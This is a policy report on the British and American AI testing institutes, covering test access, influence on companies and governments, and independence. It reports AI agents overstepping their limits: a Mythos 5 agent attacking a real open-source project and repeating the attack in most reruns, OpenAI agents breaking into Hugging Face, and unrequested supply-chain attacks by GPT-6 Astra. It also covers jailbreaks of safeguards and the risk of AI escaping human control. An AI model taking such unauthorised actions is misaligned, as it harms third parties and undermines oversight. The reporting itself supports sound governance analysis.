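The National Nuclear Security Administration's work with Anthropic is the closest thing to a solution in the American system, because the people who run the tests already have the relevant classified knowledge. But nuclear weapons are a narrow subject for which one agency is clearly responsible, and no single American agency has the knowledge to assess hacking, biology and loss of control together.

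### Proposals for a British law

Labour's manifesto for the 2024 election promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* complained in December 2025 that no bill had followed. A year later the government was still asking companies to cooperate. The Prime Minister's Office promised on 30 November 2026 to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which will make essential services and data centres report serious attacks within 24 hours. The announcement did not include a power to inspect AI models.

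After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the chair of the Commons science committee asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Later that month the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called for a dedicated AI bill. Its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* points out that British regulators cannot test AI systems before release or block the release of those that pose unacceptable risks.

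The human rights committee wants a single AI oversight body that could set codes of practice and impose sanctions, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. Legal Cheek's *MPs call for new AI law to protect human rights* (2026) adds that high-risk systems might need approval before release. The committee is mainly concerned with privacy, discrimination and people's ability to challenge decisions. These are good reasons for a law, but a regulator designed around them might not have the staff or clearance to examine an unreleased model's hacking ability.

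In November the Commons business committee proposed a law closer to UK AISI's work. It listed ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of any statutory power to access models. The committee wants a regulator that could pause high-risk training and prohibit releases, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. UK AISI would supply the evidence, ministers would decide how much risk was acceptable, and the regulator would enforce their decision. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026), the committee's chair complained that UK AISI had gone almost two months without confirming a meeting the committee requested in July.

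Advocates of a law disagree about whether UK AISI should become the regulator. ControlAI, a campaign group, wants it to license frontier developers. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that regulatory powers would threaten UK AISI's standing as a trusted technical body. The business committee's plan would keep UK AISI separate from the regulator, but this may protect trust less than its supporters hope, because companies would know that anything they showed UK AISI could reach the regulator. The regulator would also have to recruit from the same small pool of specialists as UK AISI, or it would have legal authority without the expertise to understand the evidence.

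According to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*, Members of Parliament have also introduced their own bills, most recently an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. Such bills seldom pass without government support.

### Voluntary or compulsory access?

Voluntary access has worked quickly. Two days after UK AISI published its results for Mythos Preview, the government wrote to business leaders about the increased risk of cyber-attacks. A formal demand for access would probably have taken longer, because the company would have had time to object.

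Companies that cooperate voluntarily may also do more than a law would require. After the July incident, Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from a point in the record just before it attacked the open-source project. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that the model began the attack in 83% of the reruns, compared with 0–13% for three other models. Anthropic published this unflattering result on the same day as UK AISI's analysis. A company that a regulator was investigating might have handed over the records and left the extra experiments to somebody else.

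A company's goodwill does not guarantee access if a foreign government can overrule the company. For example, a more trusting relationship with Anthropic would not necessarily have got UK AISI access to Mythos 5.1.

The earlier invented example, in which 10 of 100 new models are dangerous, can be extended to show when compelling companies to give access would do more good than harm. A model is held back if it fails either the developer's test or the government's. The government's test catches 80% of dangerous models, but might catch only 60% if compulsion makes companies cooperate less.

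| Arrangement | Models the government tests | Expected cost per model |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary, no refusals | 100 | 3.0 |
| Voluntary, 10 refusals, 1 of them a dangerous model | 90 | 3.3 |
| Voluntary, 10 refusals, 5 of them dangerous models | 90 | 5.3 |
| Compulsory, with less cooperation | 100 | 4.2 |

If companies withhold models at random, a few refusals do little damage, and voluntary access remains better. Compulsory access becomes better once three or more of the ten missing models are dangerous. This is quite plausible, because governments and companies have the most reason to restrict the models that are best at hacking. Mythos 5.1, for example, had relaxed safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to approved partners. An institute that tested 90% of new models could therefore miss much of the danger.

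Legally requiring access could be less hostile than the example assumes. TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK* reports that OpenAI now supports mandatory safety requirements and independent assessment, though it adds that OpenAI has an interest in rules that rich companies can afford more easily than their rivals. Even so, a company that has asked for regulation will find it harder to object to an inspection. A legal duty could also help a company resist informal pressure from the White House, because the company could say that British law left it no choice.

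This would work only while the pressure remained informal. The export controls of June 2026 were legally binding, and a company subject to both laws would probably obey the government of the country where it has its headquarters, staff and data centres. Britain could make early access a condition of selling a model to British customers. Most companies would probably accept that condition for a product they wanted to sell worldwide, but it would have little effect on a model offered only to Americans.

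## Have the findings changed what companies and governments do?

UK AISI has found weaknesses in models before their release and has warned a prime minister that AI may advance beyond human control. It is much harder to establish that a company or government did anything differently as a result.

Reports, software and test results show only that an institute has been active. A decision that cites an institute's work is better evidence of influence, although a minister may cite a finding to support an existing plan. The most convincing evidence would show that a decision would have been different without the institute. This is rarely available, because nobody can see how a model's release would have gone without the test. The details are also usually confidential, and the people who know them, in the companies, the institute and the government, all benefit from saying that their cooperation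 works.

### Fixes by developers

Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament on 27 March 2026 that the institute's tests had identified "a large number of AI model vulnerabilities", which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had addressed before release (answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament). If he is right, testing has changed products that millions of people use. But he named no model and described no vulnerability, so outsiders cannot check the claim.

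The minister responsible for the institute had made similar claims before. In December 2025 he spoke in a DSIT statement of working with developers to find vulnerabilities and fix them before models were in wide use. In another answer in Parallel Parliament, from early March, he wrote that work with industry and allies had "improved AI model security". Because all these statements come from him, the repetition adds little evidence. The institute itself reported finding dozens of vulnerabilities in its 2025 biosecurity tests, but companies may not have fixed all of them.

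In its annual report for 2025–26, the science department (DSIT) credits the institute with testing more than 30 models, securing access agreements with the main developers and publishing its first report on trends in frontier AI. These are outputs or means of producing them, and the report's account of the institute's year gives no example of a developer that fixed a flaw or delayed a release.

A system card, the document a developer publishes about a new model and its tests, can be better evidence than a minister's summary, because the developer knows what it changed and has to admit to a flaw to take credit for fixing it. Readers still have to take the developer's word that the fix works, since they usually cannot try the original attack. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) explains that it "cannot publish the full scope of our methods and research objectives" because its work is sensitive.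 This is a good reason to keep a jailbreak secret while it still works on other companies' models, but a weaker reason to withhold totals. AISI could publish, after a delay of some months, how many serious weaknesses it reported to each company and how long each took to fix, without describing any attacks.

Better records could also show how much the institute's tests add to the developer's own. In an invented example, a developer and an institute test the same model separately and record their findings before seeing each other's. The developer finds 50 weaknesses and the institute finds 40, with 30 on both lists, so the institute's contribution is the 10 weaknesses that the developer missed.

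The overlap also gives an estimate of how many weaknesses both testers missed. The developer found 30 of the institute's 40, or 75%. If the 50 weaknesses on the developer's list are also 75% of the total, there are about 67 (50 / 0.75). The two lists together contain 60, so both testers missed about 7. The true number is probably higher, because both tend to find the easy ones. The method also needs agreed rules for when two similar attacks count as one weakness, and a developer willing to share its list.

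Without such records, it is hard to tell who is responsible for even an encouraging trend. Red-teamers needed about 40 times as long to find a universal jailbreak in newer models as in older ones. Companies may have learned from the institute's attacks, but their own red teams or the risk of losing customers over poor safeguards could also explain the improvement. Comparing companies that work closely with the institute with those that don't wouldn't settle the matter, because companies that invite testers in probably cared more about safeguards already.

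UK AISI had a fairly clear effect in one case. After a Mythos 5 agent attacked an open-source project during the institute's tests in July 2026, Anthropic reran the model from just before the attack and published how often it attacked again. Anthropic needed the record from the institute's test to do this. However, this was an investigation, and measuring how often a model misbehaves is only a first step towards correcting it.

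### Weaknesses that companies left open

By December 2025, UK AISI had bypassed the safeguards of every system it had tested. Developers may still have acted on its findings, because a developer can block every jailbreak that testers report and still have no general defence against them.

It is harder to tell whether testing affected the release of GPT-6 Astra. Before OpenAI released the model in September 2026, the institute saw it carry out unrequested supply-chain attacks in a simulation with its cyber filters off. OpenAI could reasonably rely on the filters that the testers had removed, and it may have strengthened them after seeing the result. But the published test results don't show whether OpenAI delayed the release, changed a safeguard or did nothing in response. Under a voluntary system, outsiders may not be able to tell whether a company took a finding seriously.

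### Everyday advice to government

Much of an institute's influence on government probably comes through unpublished briefings. In his answer of 27 March, Narayan also said that UK AISI shares its insights with departments to help them manage risks to critical national infrastructure, such as power and water supplies. He had been asked how the institute systematically receives information about incidents involving AI in that infrastructure. His reply described research and collaboration with developers but named no such mechanism. The institute may therefore know much less about how models fail in a power station than about how they behave in its own tests.

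There is more public evidence of influence in cyber defence. The AI Security Institute lists joint work with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) on how defenders can use advanced AI to stay ahead of attackers. The NCSC also relies on the institute's estimate of how soon open-weight models will match closed ones, so the institute's research affects the advice that British organisations receive. This does not show whether those organisations then improve their defences.

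UK AISI's effect is hard to isolate, even when the government acts soon after the institute publishes its findings. In April 2026, ministers wrote to business leaders about the growing risk of cyber-attacks two days after the institute published its results for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced the model several days before those results, so ministers might have written anyway. The results did let them give the warning without relying entirely on the company's account of its own product.

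DSIT's list of main risks gives little sign of the institute's influence. None of the ten risks the department recorded at the end of March 2026 is specifically about advanced AI, though one concerns cyber resilience and another the failure to spot important technologies. This is weak evidence, because the list covers threats to the department's objectives rather than to the country.

The institute's part in responding to real attacks is also unclear. In late November 2026, a cyber-attack forced the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits and state pensions, to take some services offline. Prime Minister Andy Burnham believed that the attackers had used AI tools. He ordered an investigation and asked for reviews of the lessons for government and of every department's cyber defences. When his office announced these steps, it did not mention a role for UK AISI in any of them.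 This may be sensible, because investigating an attack takes different skills from testing a model, but the investigators' findings would help the institute design more realistic tests.

Inspect, the institute's testing software, has influenced other testers. DSIT calls it "an international reference point for AI evaluations". Outsiders can examine it and build on it, which they cannot do with a confidential briefing. But its users might otherwise have chosen another tool or written their own, and an organisation that tests with Inspect can still ignore the results.

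There is less evidence about the American centre's influence. President Trump's June 2026 order gave it a role in designing a classified hacking benchmark, so the government evidently wanted its expertise. But that same month, officials reportedly told the centre to pause publishing its evaluation reports. Its findings may still reach decision-makers, but outsiders are less able to link them to decisions.

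### The letter of 29 November 2026

The best-documented case of an institute's advice reaching a head of government is the four-page *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), signed by UK AISI's directors. It concerned recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement. Companies already use their models to help build the next ones, and the directors wrote that the prospect of doing so without people "has come a lot closer in recent months".

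The directors thought that AI might outgrow people's ability to supervise and control it if development continued as it was, but said they were "highly uncertain". They were firmer about existing safety techniques, writing that these have "significant limitations" and that there is "no reliable evidence" they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. Both passages appear in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. According to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, which relays a Politico report, the directors added that signs of self-improvement might appear only after it had begun.

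The difference in confidence makes sense, because an institute that has spent three years testing models and their safeguards is well placed to judge whether evidence for a safety technique exists, but has much less to go on when forecasting how quickly AI will improve itself. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* provides some relevant evidence, measuring performance on simplified versions of AI research and of self-replication, in which a model copies itself to other computers. But a model that does well on simplified research tasks may still be unable to run a research programme.

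The warning lost some of its caution as it spread. Burnham read the directors' caveat aloud to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. But he also told them that "we're at the tipping point", according to the Associated Press (2026), whereas his office wrote that the world was approaching one. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* left out the words "highly uncertain". It also presented the institute's figures on cyber tasks as the research behind his remarks, though those figures show rapid progress at hacking, which is at best indirect evidence of a model's ability to do AI research.

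### What followed the letter

On 30 November Burnham announced an AI Cabinet committee, which he will chair, and proposed four guardrails for countries to agree on. Under his proposal, people should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors. He wants the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to adopt a "Manchester Compact" on AI when Britain hosts its summit on 27–28 November 2027.

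The Prime Minister's Office promised that UK AISI would publish details of new international standards, for discussion, before the G20's next meeting in Miami. Burnham also offered other countries the use of the institute's expertise.

Several of the measures that he listed that day were older than the letter:

| Measure | When the government began or announced it | Status in early December 2026 |
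|---|---|---|
| AI Cabinet committee | 30 November 2026 | Announced |
| Four guardrails for a G20 agreement | 30 November 2026 | Proposed; no country has to follow them |
| International standards from UK AISI | 30 November 2026 | Promised for discussion |
| Review of all departments' cyber defences | After the DWP attack | Ordered |
| £500 million for AI testing, cyber defence and protecting public services | Budget, before the letter | Allocated |
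| National Cyber Action Plan | Before the letter, presumably | Due on 9 December |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | November 2025 | Not yet law |

The committee comes closest to an immediate change, because a prime minister can set one up without legislation. It can make departments act together, but it gives the government no new power over AI companies. Nothing in the table requires a developer to change, delay or disclose a model. Burnham promised an amendment to the cyber-security bill, but it would only commit the government to reviewing whether the bill's rules should cover government services.

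The timing also makes it doubtful that the letter alone prompted the announcements. Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on Saturday 28 November. The letter is dated Sunday, and he made the announcements on Monday. His office is unlikely to have thought up a Cabinet committee and an international agreement in a day. He had been talking to the institute in the preceding days, and its advice then may have mattered more than the letter, which gave him something to show Parliament and the public.

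The attack on the DWP was another likely cause. Burnham also told MPs that the NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* notes that he gave no breakdown, and the rise may partly reflect more victims looking for signs of AI. Even so, the attack had just disrupted some of the department's services, which gave the prime minister reason to act even without the letter. Tom Ough of UnHerd, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, thinks it took both the attack and the letter to get Burnham "truly exercised" about AI.

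The international plan will be difficult to carry out. The G20 works by consensus, and Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. The summit is also a year away. At the institute's estimated rate of progress, models would by then be able to complete cyber tasks almost six times as long as they can now. Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait for the summit before acting.

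### Statements or action?

One can read this record as evidence that institutes help ministers make statements while binding action is delayed. This criticism predates the letter. In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Breese (2026) argued in October that the government presented itself as a global leader on AI regulation while struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should cover. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described the institute as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grew. A respected institute can even make delay easier, because ministers asked for a law can point to its tests instead.

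The institute's defenders can reply that its purpose was early warning. Its original mission was to "minimise surprise", and Parliament never gave it the power to stop anything. On this view, it should be judged on whether the government knew more, and sooner, than it would have without the institute.

The evidence is mixed. The Financial Times, also quoted in The Week, wrote that AI seemed a "largely peripheral" issue for Burnham when he took office in July 2026. By then UK AISI had published its results for Mythos Preview and estimated how soon open-weight models would catch up. Despite these warnings, AI did not become one of Burnham's main concerns for another four months. The institute was itself surprised that summer when agents in its own test targeted real people.

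Yet the institute was clearly useful once Burnham did turn to the subject, because he could compare what Amodei and Hassabis told him about their own industry with advice from public employees who had tested the companies' models. This may not have changed what he announced, but without the institute he would have had to rely much more on the companies when deciding what to believe.

Early warning is useful only if it leaves enough time to act, and British legislation is slow. The government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025. By May 2026 it had completed its committee stage in the House of Commons but had yet to reach the House of Lords (DSIT, 2026), and it still wasn't law at the end of November 2026. If a bill on AI models took as long, a warning would have to come more than a year before the danger. The institute has trouble predicting that far ahead, since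 models released in 2026 solved a test that it had expected to remain unsolved beyond the end of that year. This is a reason to pass limited emergency powers in advance rather than wait for an unmistakable warning.

### Audits of the institute's performance

Few official bodies have examined whether UK AISI achieves its aims. The National Audit Office (NAO), which audits government spending for Parliament, does not appear to have published a study of the institute. The NAO's *DSIT overview 2024-25* (2025) covers the whole department and reports, for example, that the department spent £735.5 million less than its estimate that year. The institute accounts for a tiny part of such totals, so they can't be used to judge the value of its work.

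DSIT's own performance measures don't capture the institute's effect either. The department places the institute under an objective called "technology you can trust". The only indicator for that objective is the share of adults who report seeing potentially harmful content online, which fell from 68% in mid-2024 to 66% in mid-2025. UK AISI could do its job well or badly without changing that figure. The department's budget includes another £240 million for the institute, which is enough to justify giving it its own measure, such as the share of serious weaknesses that developers fix before release.

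Parliamentary committees have paid more attention to the government's powers than to the institute's results. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the chair of the House of Commons science committee wrote to Narayan in September 2026 to ask whether the rules for reporting incidents were adequate and how confident the government was in developers' own safety tests. She did not ask what UK AISI had found in OpenAI's models beforehand, or whether OpenAI had acted on it. The business committee later complained that the institute was slow to confirm a meeting, but that complaint was about its accountability to Parliament. The gaps in British safeguards that the committee listed were mostly for ministers to close.

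The NAO could answer some questions that outsiders cannot, because it has a legal right to see government documents. It could read the institute's confidential reports to developers and trace what happened to each reported weakness. But it has no such right to an AI company's internal records, so it would need the company's help to learn which weaknesses the company would have found by itself.

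## How independent are the institutes of ministers and of AI companies?

An institute may be independent of the government but not of the companies it tests, or the other way round. Companies want favourable findings about their products, and ministers may want them too if they are promoting the industry. Becoming more independent of one can make an institute more dependent on the other. For example, an institute that accepts no help from companies needs more public money and a government willing to demand access to their products on its behalf.

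### What protects an institute

A minister cannot abolish an institute established by statute, or change its duties, without the legislature. A director with a fixed term can give unwelcome advice with less fear of dismissal. Funding settled several years ahead makes it harder to punish the institute by cutting its budget, and a right to publish makes its results harder to suppress. Conflict-of-interest rules cover staff who own shares in an AI company, used to work for one or hope to join one.

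| Protection | Guards mainly against | UK AISI | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding statute | Ministers | No; part of a government department | No; a House bill would provide one |
| Director's term fixed by law | Ministers | No | No |
| Secure funding | Ministers and companies | Money promised for several years, which ministers can change | Yearly funding and a two-year loan |
| Legal right to publish | Ministers and companies | No, but it publishes often | No; officials told it to stop in June 2026 |
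| Conflict-of-interest rules | Companies | General civil-service rules | General federal ethics law |

The British institute has little more formal protection than the American one. British ministers could stop its reports, but they have let it publish, and Burnham read part of its directors' warning aloud to MPs. American officials have used their power over the American centre much more freely.

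### The American centre's new mission

The US AI Safety Institute was created under a 2023 directive from President Biden. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) describes the institute's partnerships with more than 200 universities, companies and allies. President Trump repealed Biden's executive order on AI within hours of taking office in January 2025. The institute survived, but no law of its own protected its mission from change. According to Capacity's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'*, Wired reported early that year that staff had been told to prioritise reducing "ideological bias" in AI models.

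In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He argued that earlier officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The centre would focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyber-attacks and biological and chemical weapons, and on foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described its main role as "more or less the same", since it kept its evaluations, guidance and voluntary agreements with companies.

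Oduro (2025) writes in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* that the centre is now "industry's primary point of contact" in government, whereas the earlier institute had also set out to work with academics and civil society. But Oduro adds that the earlier institute turned a planned working group on society and technology into one on safety and security. It was therefore already giving less attention to discrimination before Trump returned to office.

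### Two directors in four months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead the centre, but he lasted only four days. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the department said it had decided to go in a different direction and had chosen Chris Fall while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining. But a Wall Street Journal report, carried in Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, says that the White House abruptly asked Burns to resign, and that some officials blamed the White House's feud with Anthropic.

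Both accounts could be partly true, since the department might have changed direction because the White House told it to. Either way, nothing prevented the dismissal of a specialist who had just accepted the job, which may discourage other candidates.

The White House was also gaining a say in how the centre operated. According to CNA, a senior Commerce official said that around that time Lutnick had invited two White House officials to co-manage the centre. They were Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The department announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May but removed the announcement from its website within a week, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The Wall Street Journal's sources said White House officials had ordered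 the removal while they completed an executive order on model testing.

Fall resigned on 20 July, after three months (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). The Commerce Department gave no reason (Quartz, 2026), but one of its officials said everyone had understood the appointment to be temporary (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). This is plausible, because the department had needed to replace Burns at very short notice. Arvind Raman became acting director while also running NIST, the centre's parent agency, where he had started only three weeks earlier. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but the post was still vacant in November.

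### The halt to public reports

In early June 2026, Cairncross and other officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while they implemented the new executive order. The centre continued to test models and share results within the government. According to the Hindustan Times, some officials saw the halt as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain more control over testing, and complained that the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing.

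A reasonable argument for some secrecy is that a detailed report on a model's hacking ability could reveal what American agencies know or help attackers choose a tool. But this doesn't justify stopping every report, because an institute can publish a score and a short description of the test while keeping the methods secret. UK AISI did much the same with its hardest cyber simulation.

The halt was not complete. In July the centre and UK AISI jointly published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, the Chinese open-weight model. They found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, quoted this finding in a letter to Lutnick on 13 August (Khanna, 2026). He also complained that the centre had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The halt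 therefore got in the way of one of the administration's own aims, since under Trump's AI plan the centre was supposed to study this and publish the results "as appropriate".

Selective publication can mislead people even if every report is accurate. Suppose American and Chinese models are equally good on average, and the difference between their scores varies across comparisons with a standard deviation of 10 points (an invented figure). If the centre published only the comparisons that the American model won, the average published lead would be about 8 points. There is no evidence that the centre chose its reports this way, but a reader can't rule it out without knowing how many assessments remain unpublished.

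Khanna asked specifically why the directors had left, why the agreements had been deleted and why the reports had been blocked, and wanted answers by 1 September. ABC News dates Congress's questions about the reports to August, but concern about the centre began earlier and came from both parties. In June, the office of Ted Budd, a Republican senator, published a letter that cited the news of the halt and praised the centre's public comparisons of Chinese and American models (U.S. Senate (2026)).

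On 3 August, five Democratic senators called the administration's way of restricting access to models "ad hoc and unpredictable", according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. They argued that foreign customers may turn to Chinese models if American ones can become unavailable without explanation, and that a predictable system needs a law.

The rules for the new testing system are secret too. The White House finished its voluntary framework in August but did not publish it, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports. In November, Cairncross's office declined to produce key documents about the framework, despite an agreement with a non-profit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Companies can ask officials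 what they are expected to do under the framework, but the public can't tell whether it is demanding.

### The White House and the Super Intelligence Force

The centre became CAISSI, its third name in three years, after Trump's September 2026 order on the term "super intelligence". The order covers agencies' communications, websites and non-statutory documents, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. The change to the centre's reporting line affected its work more than the renaming did.

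On 8 November the Associated Press reported, in an article carried by ABC News, that the administration had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to a White House office, citing two unnamed former government officials. In October, CNA had relayed a similar story from The Information, in which a White House official said that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. The two reports support each other, though they may share sources.

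Officially, CAISSI still belongs to NIST and the Commerce Department. An informal reporting line to the White House makes it harder to tell who is responsible for a decision. If CAISSI drops a planned test, for example, the Commerce Secretary can tell Congress that he gave no such instruction, and the White House can say that it does not run the centre.

On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a separate body to coordinate the government's work on AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the federal personnel office. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that they answer to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The four do not include Kratsios, Cairncross or anyone from CAISSI. The force therefore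 advises on policy alongside the officials who reportedly oversee the testers.

The force could still give CAISSI a clearer job. Scott Kupor, the force's vice chair, suggested that private auditors could report to company boards while officials kept the ability to verify compliance and take enforcement action, according to MeriTalk. To verify compliance, officials would need testers like CAISSI's. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research and advocacy group, is more worried about the choice of leaders. He told the Associated Press that the appointments of Clayton and the Pentagon's technology chief reflect an approach to model safety based on secrecy and executive discretion, at the expense of privacy, civil rights and consumer protection.

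### Does closeness to the president help?

The administration's main reason for bringing CAISSI closer to the White House is coordination. The White House official quoted by The Information said that problems with the Commerce Department had shown that CAISSI's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes decisions about AI. In June a White House spokeswoman had likewise described the president's AI agenda as a "whole-of-government effort".

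Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* partly supports this argument. When the government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026, CAISI appears to have tested the technology only days earlier, and Fall reportedly received a technical briefing. Yet the evaluations seem to have had little effect on the decision, which came out of a struggle among advisers, Cabinet members and business leaders with access to Trump. Independence does little for an institute if nobody consults it before such decisions.

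Some people told the Associated Press that closeness might also bring money, but Congress controls most of it. Kratsios has told Congress that the centre could use more resources, yet the House bill provides only $20 million a year. Transformer reports that House rules prevented the committee from exceeding a ceiling set by the appropriations committee. It also reports that the centre has about $15 million this year, including part of a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a federal fund for modernising technology. About a third of this year's money is therefore borrowed, which makes the centre's funding less secure.

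Critics fear that the White House could alter CAISI's findings or tone them down to please the industry. No public evidence shows that it has, but CAISI publishes few reports, so outsiders would struggle to notice.

UK AISI also has close ties to the centre of government. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, advises the Prime Minister on AI, and its former interim director came from GCHQ. According to Transformer, such ties help explain why it has more influence across its government than CAISI has in Washington. The British arrangement is safer mainly because the institute also publishes its findings. If a minister misrepresents one, journalists and MPs can often compare the claim with the institute's own report. CAISI could serve the White House in the same way if it regained its freedom to publish.

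The House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write the centre's role into law, making the centre harder for a president to abolish or ignore. It would also commission a study of whether the centre should leave NIST, perhaps to become a standalone agency within the Commerce Department. But a law that lists the centre's duties would not necessarily protect its director or guarantee publication. Those protections matter more to the centre's independence than which department it belongs to, since the White House removed Burns and stopped the reports without moving the centre.

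### From "safety" to "security" in Britain

British ministers have also changed their institute's mission by announcement, without a vote in Parliament. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It would continue to study how AI could be used to develop chemical and biological weapons or carry out cyber-attacks, and would set up a team with the Home Office to study criminal uses of AI, such as fraud and child sexual abuse.

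The institute's work changed less than the new name suggests. Its tests had concentrated on severe risks well before the renaming. Since then it has studied how chatbots persuade voters and flatter users, and it funds research on making AI systems behave as intended, none of which is security in the ordinary sense.

The Ada Lovelace Institute objected that the new remit left out harms to ordinary people. Defenders of the change can reply that other regulators already deal with discrimination, but in Britain those regulators cannot test models before release.

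The timing also raised a question about the institute's independence. Three days before the announcement, Britain and the United States had declined to sign the declaration at an international AI summit in Paris. A British government that wanted good relations with Trump had reason to drop the word "safety", which his administration disliked. Concentrating on security may have been sensible anyway, but the episode shows that a British minister can quickly remove a subject from the institute's work.

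### Staff who come from AI companies and may return

Paul Christiano, the head of AI safety at the American centre, previously led work on aligning models at OpenAI, where Leung also worked. People with this background know how developers train and test models, and where problems are likely to be. They may also share their former employers' assumptions, still own shares in those companies, or have friends among the people they assess.

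Ordinary rules for public employees address some conflicts of interest. American law makes it a crime for federal employees to take part in a matter that affects their own financial interests, unless they have a waiver or an exemption applies. It also restricts how former employees can represent a company to the government on matters they handled, though they can usually still work for the company. British civil servants must declare relevant interests, and departments can attach conditions, such as a waiting period, to some jobs that staff take after leaving.

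These rules deal better with shares than with hopes of a future job. Suppose a tester believes that a harsh report would reduce the chance of a $2 million job at an AI company by 10 percentage points. The expected loss is $200,000, slightly more than UK AISI's maximum annual salary. That could lead the tester to stop looking after finding a few minor flaws, without falsifying anything.

The prospect of a job at an AI company can also encourage testers to be rigorous, because a company that wants strong safeguards may prefer to hire someone known for breaking them, and several companies compete for the same people. Testers also work in teams, so one person would find it hard to suppress a serious result. A longer waiting period before staff could join a company they had tested would further reduce the temptation to go easy on it, but would put off some of the people whom the institutes struggle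 to recruit. Publishing figures on how many staff join each company would do much less harm to recruitment.

Burns's dismissal shows a different danger, that a government could use a concern about conflicts of interest as an excuse to remove experts it dislikes. If officials removed him because of their quarrel with Anthropic, his past employment made him vulnerable to political pressure, whatever his loyalties were. Clear rules that apply to former employees of every company would make such removals harder.

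### Goodwill and lobbying

Both institutes need companies' permission to test unreleased models, which gives their staff a reason to be tactful. UK AISI still published unflattering results about both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in 2026. According to Transformer, the two companies' documents for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found, but none from the American centre. The American centre may have found fewer, or the companies may have kept its findings confidential.

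Companies can also support an institute for their own reasons. In a policy blueprint published in June 2026, as the White House was reining in the American centre, OpenAI called for the centre to have more resources and responsibilities. The company had also talked to administration officials about preserving the centre's power, according to the Hindustan Times. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, told reporters that the centre could do sophisticated testing and had relationships with the leading companies.

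OpenAI had an obvious interest in who tested its models. If security agencies took over testing, they might judge a model too risky and delay its release. OpenAI had reason to prefer a civilian body that it already knew and that had no power to block a release. But a company that wanted no scrutiny would be unlikely to ask for a better-funded tester, and members of both parties in Congress also wanted more money for the centre. The lobbying would be more worrying if OpenAI funded the centre, because it could then threaten to withdraw the money.

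### The AI Biosecurity Lab

Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab will depend on companies more directly. The government has promised £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million between them, so the companies could provide two-thirds of the total. The lab will use advanced AI to detect biological threats earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. According to a government description republished by The St Kitts Nevis Observer, the lab will operate as an independent non-profit with a scientific advisory committee.

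The companies' share is mainly access to their products. OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, and access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. Credits can't be used to pay salaries, and they may cost the companies less than their stated value. Researchers who build their tools around free models may also find it expensive to change supplier later.

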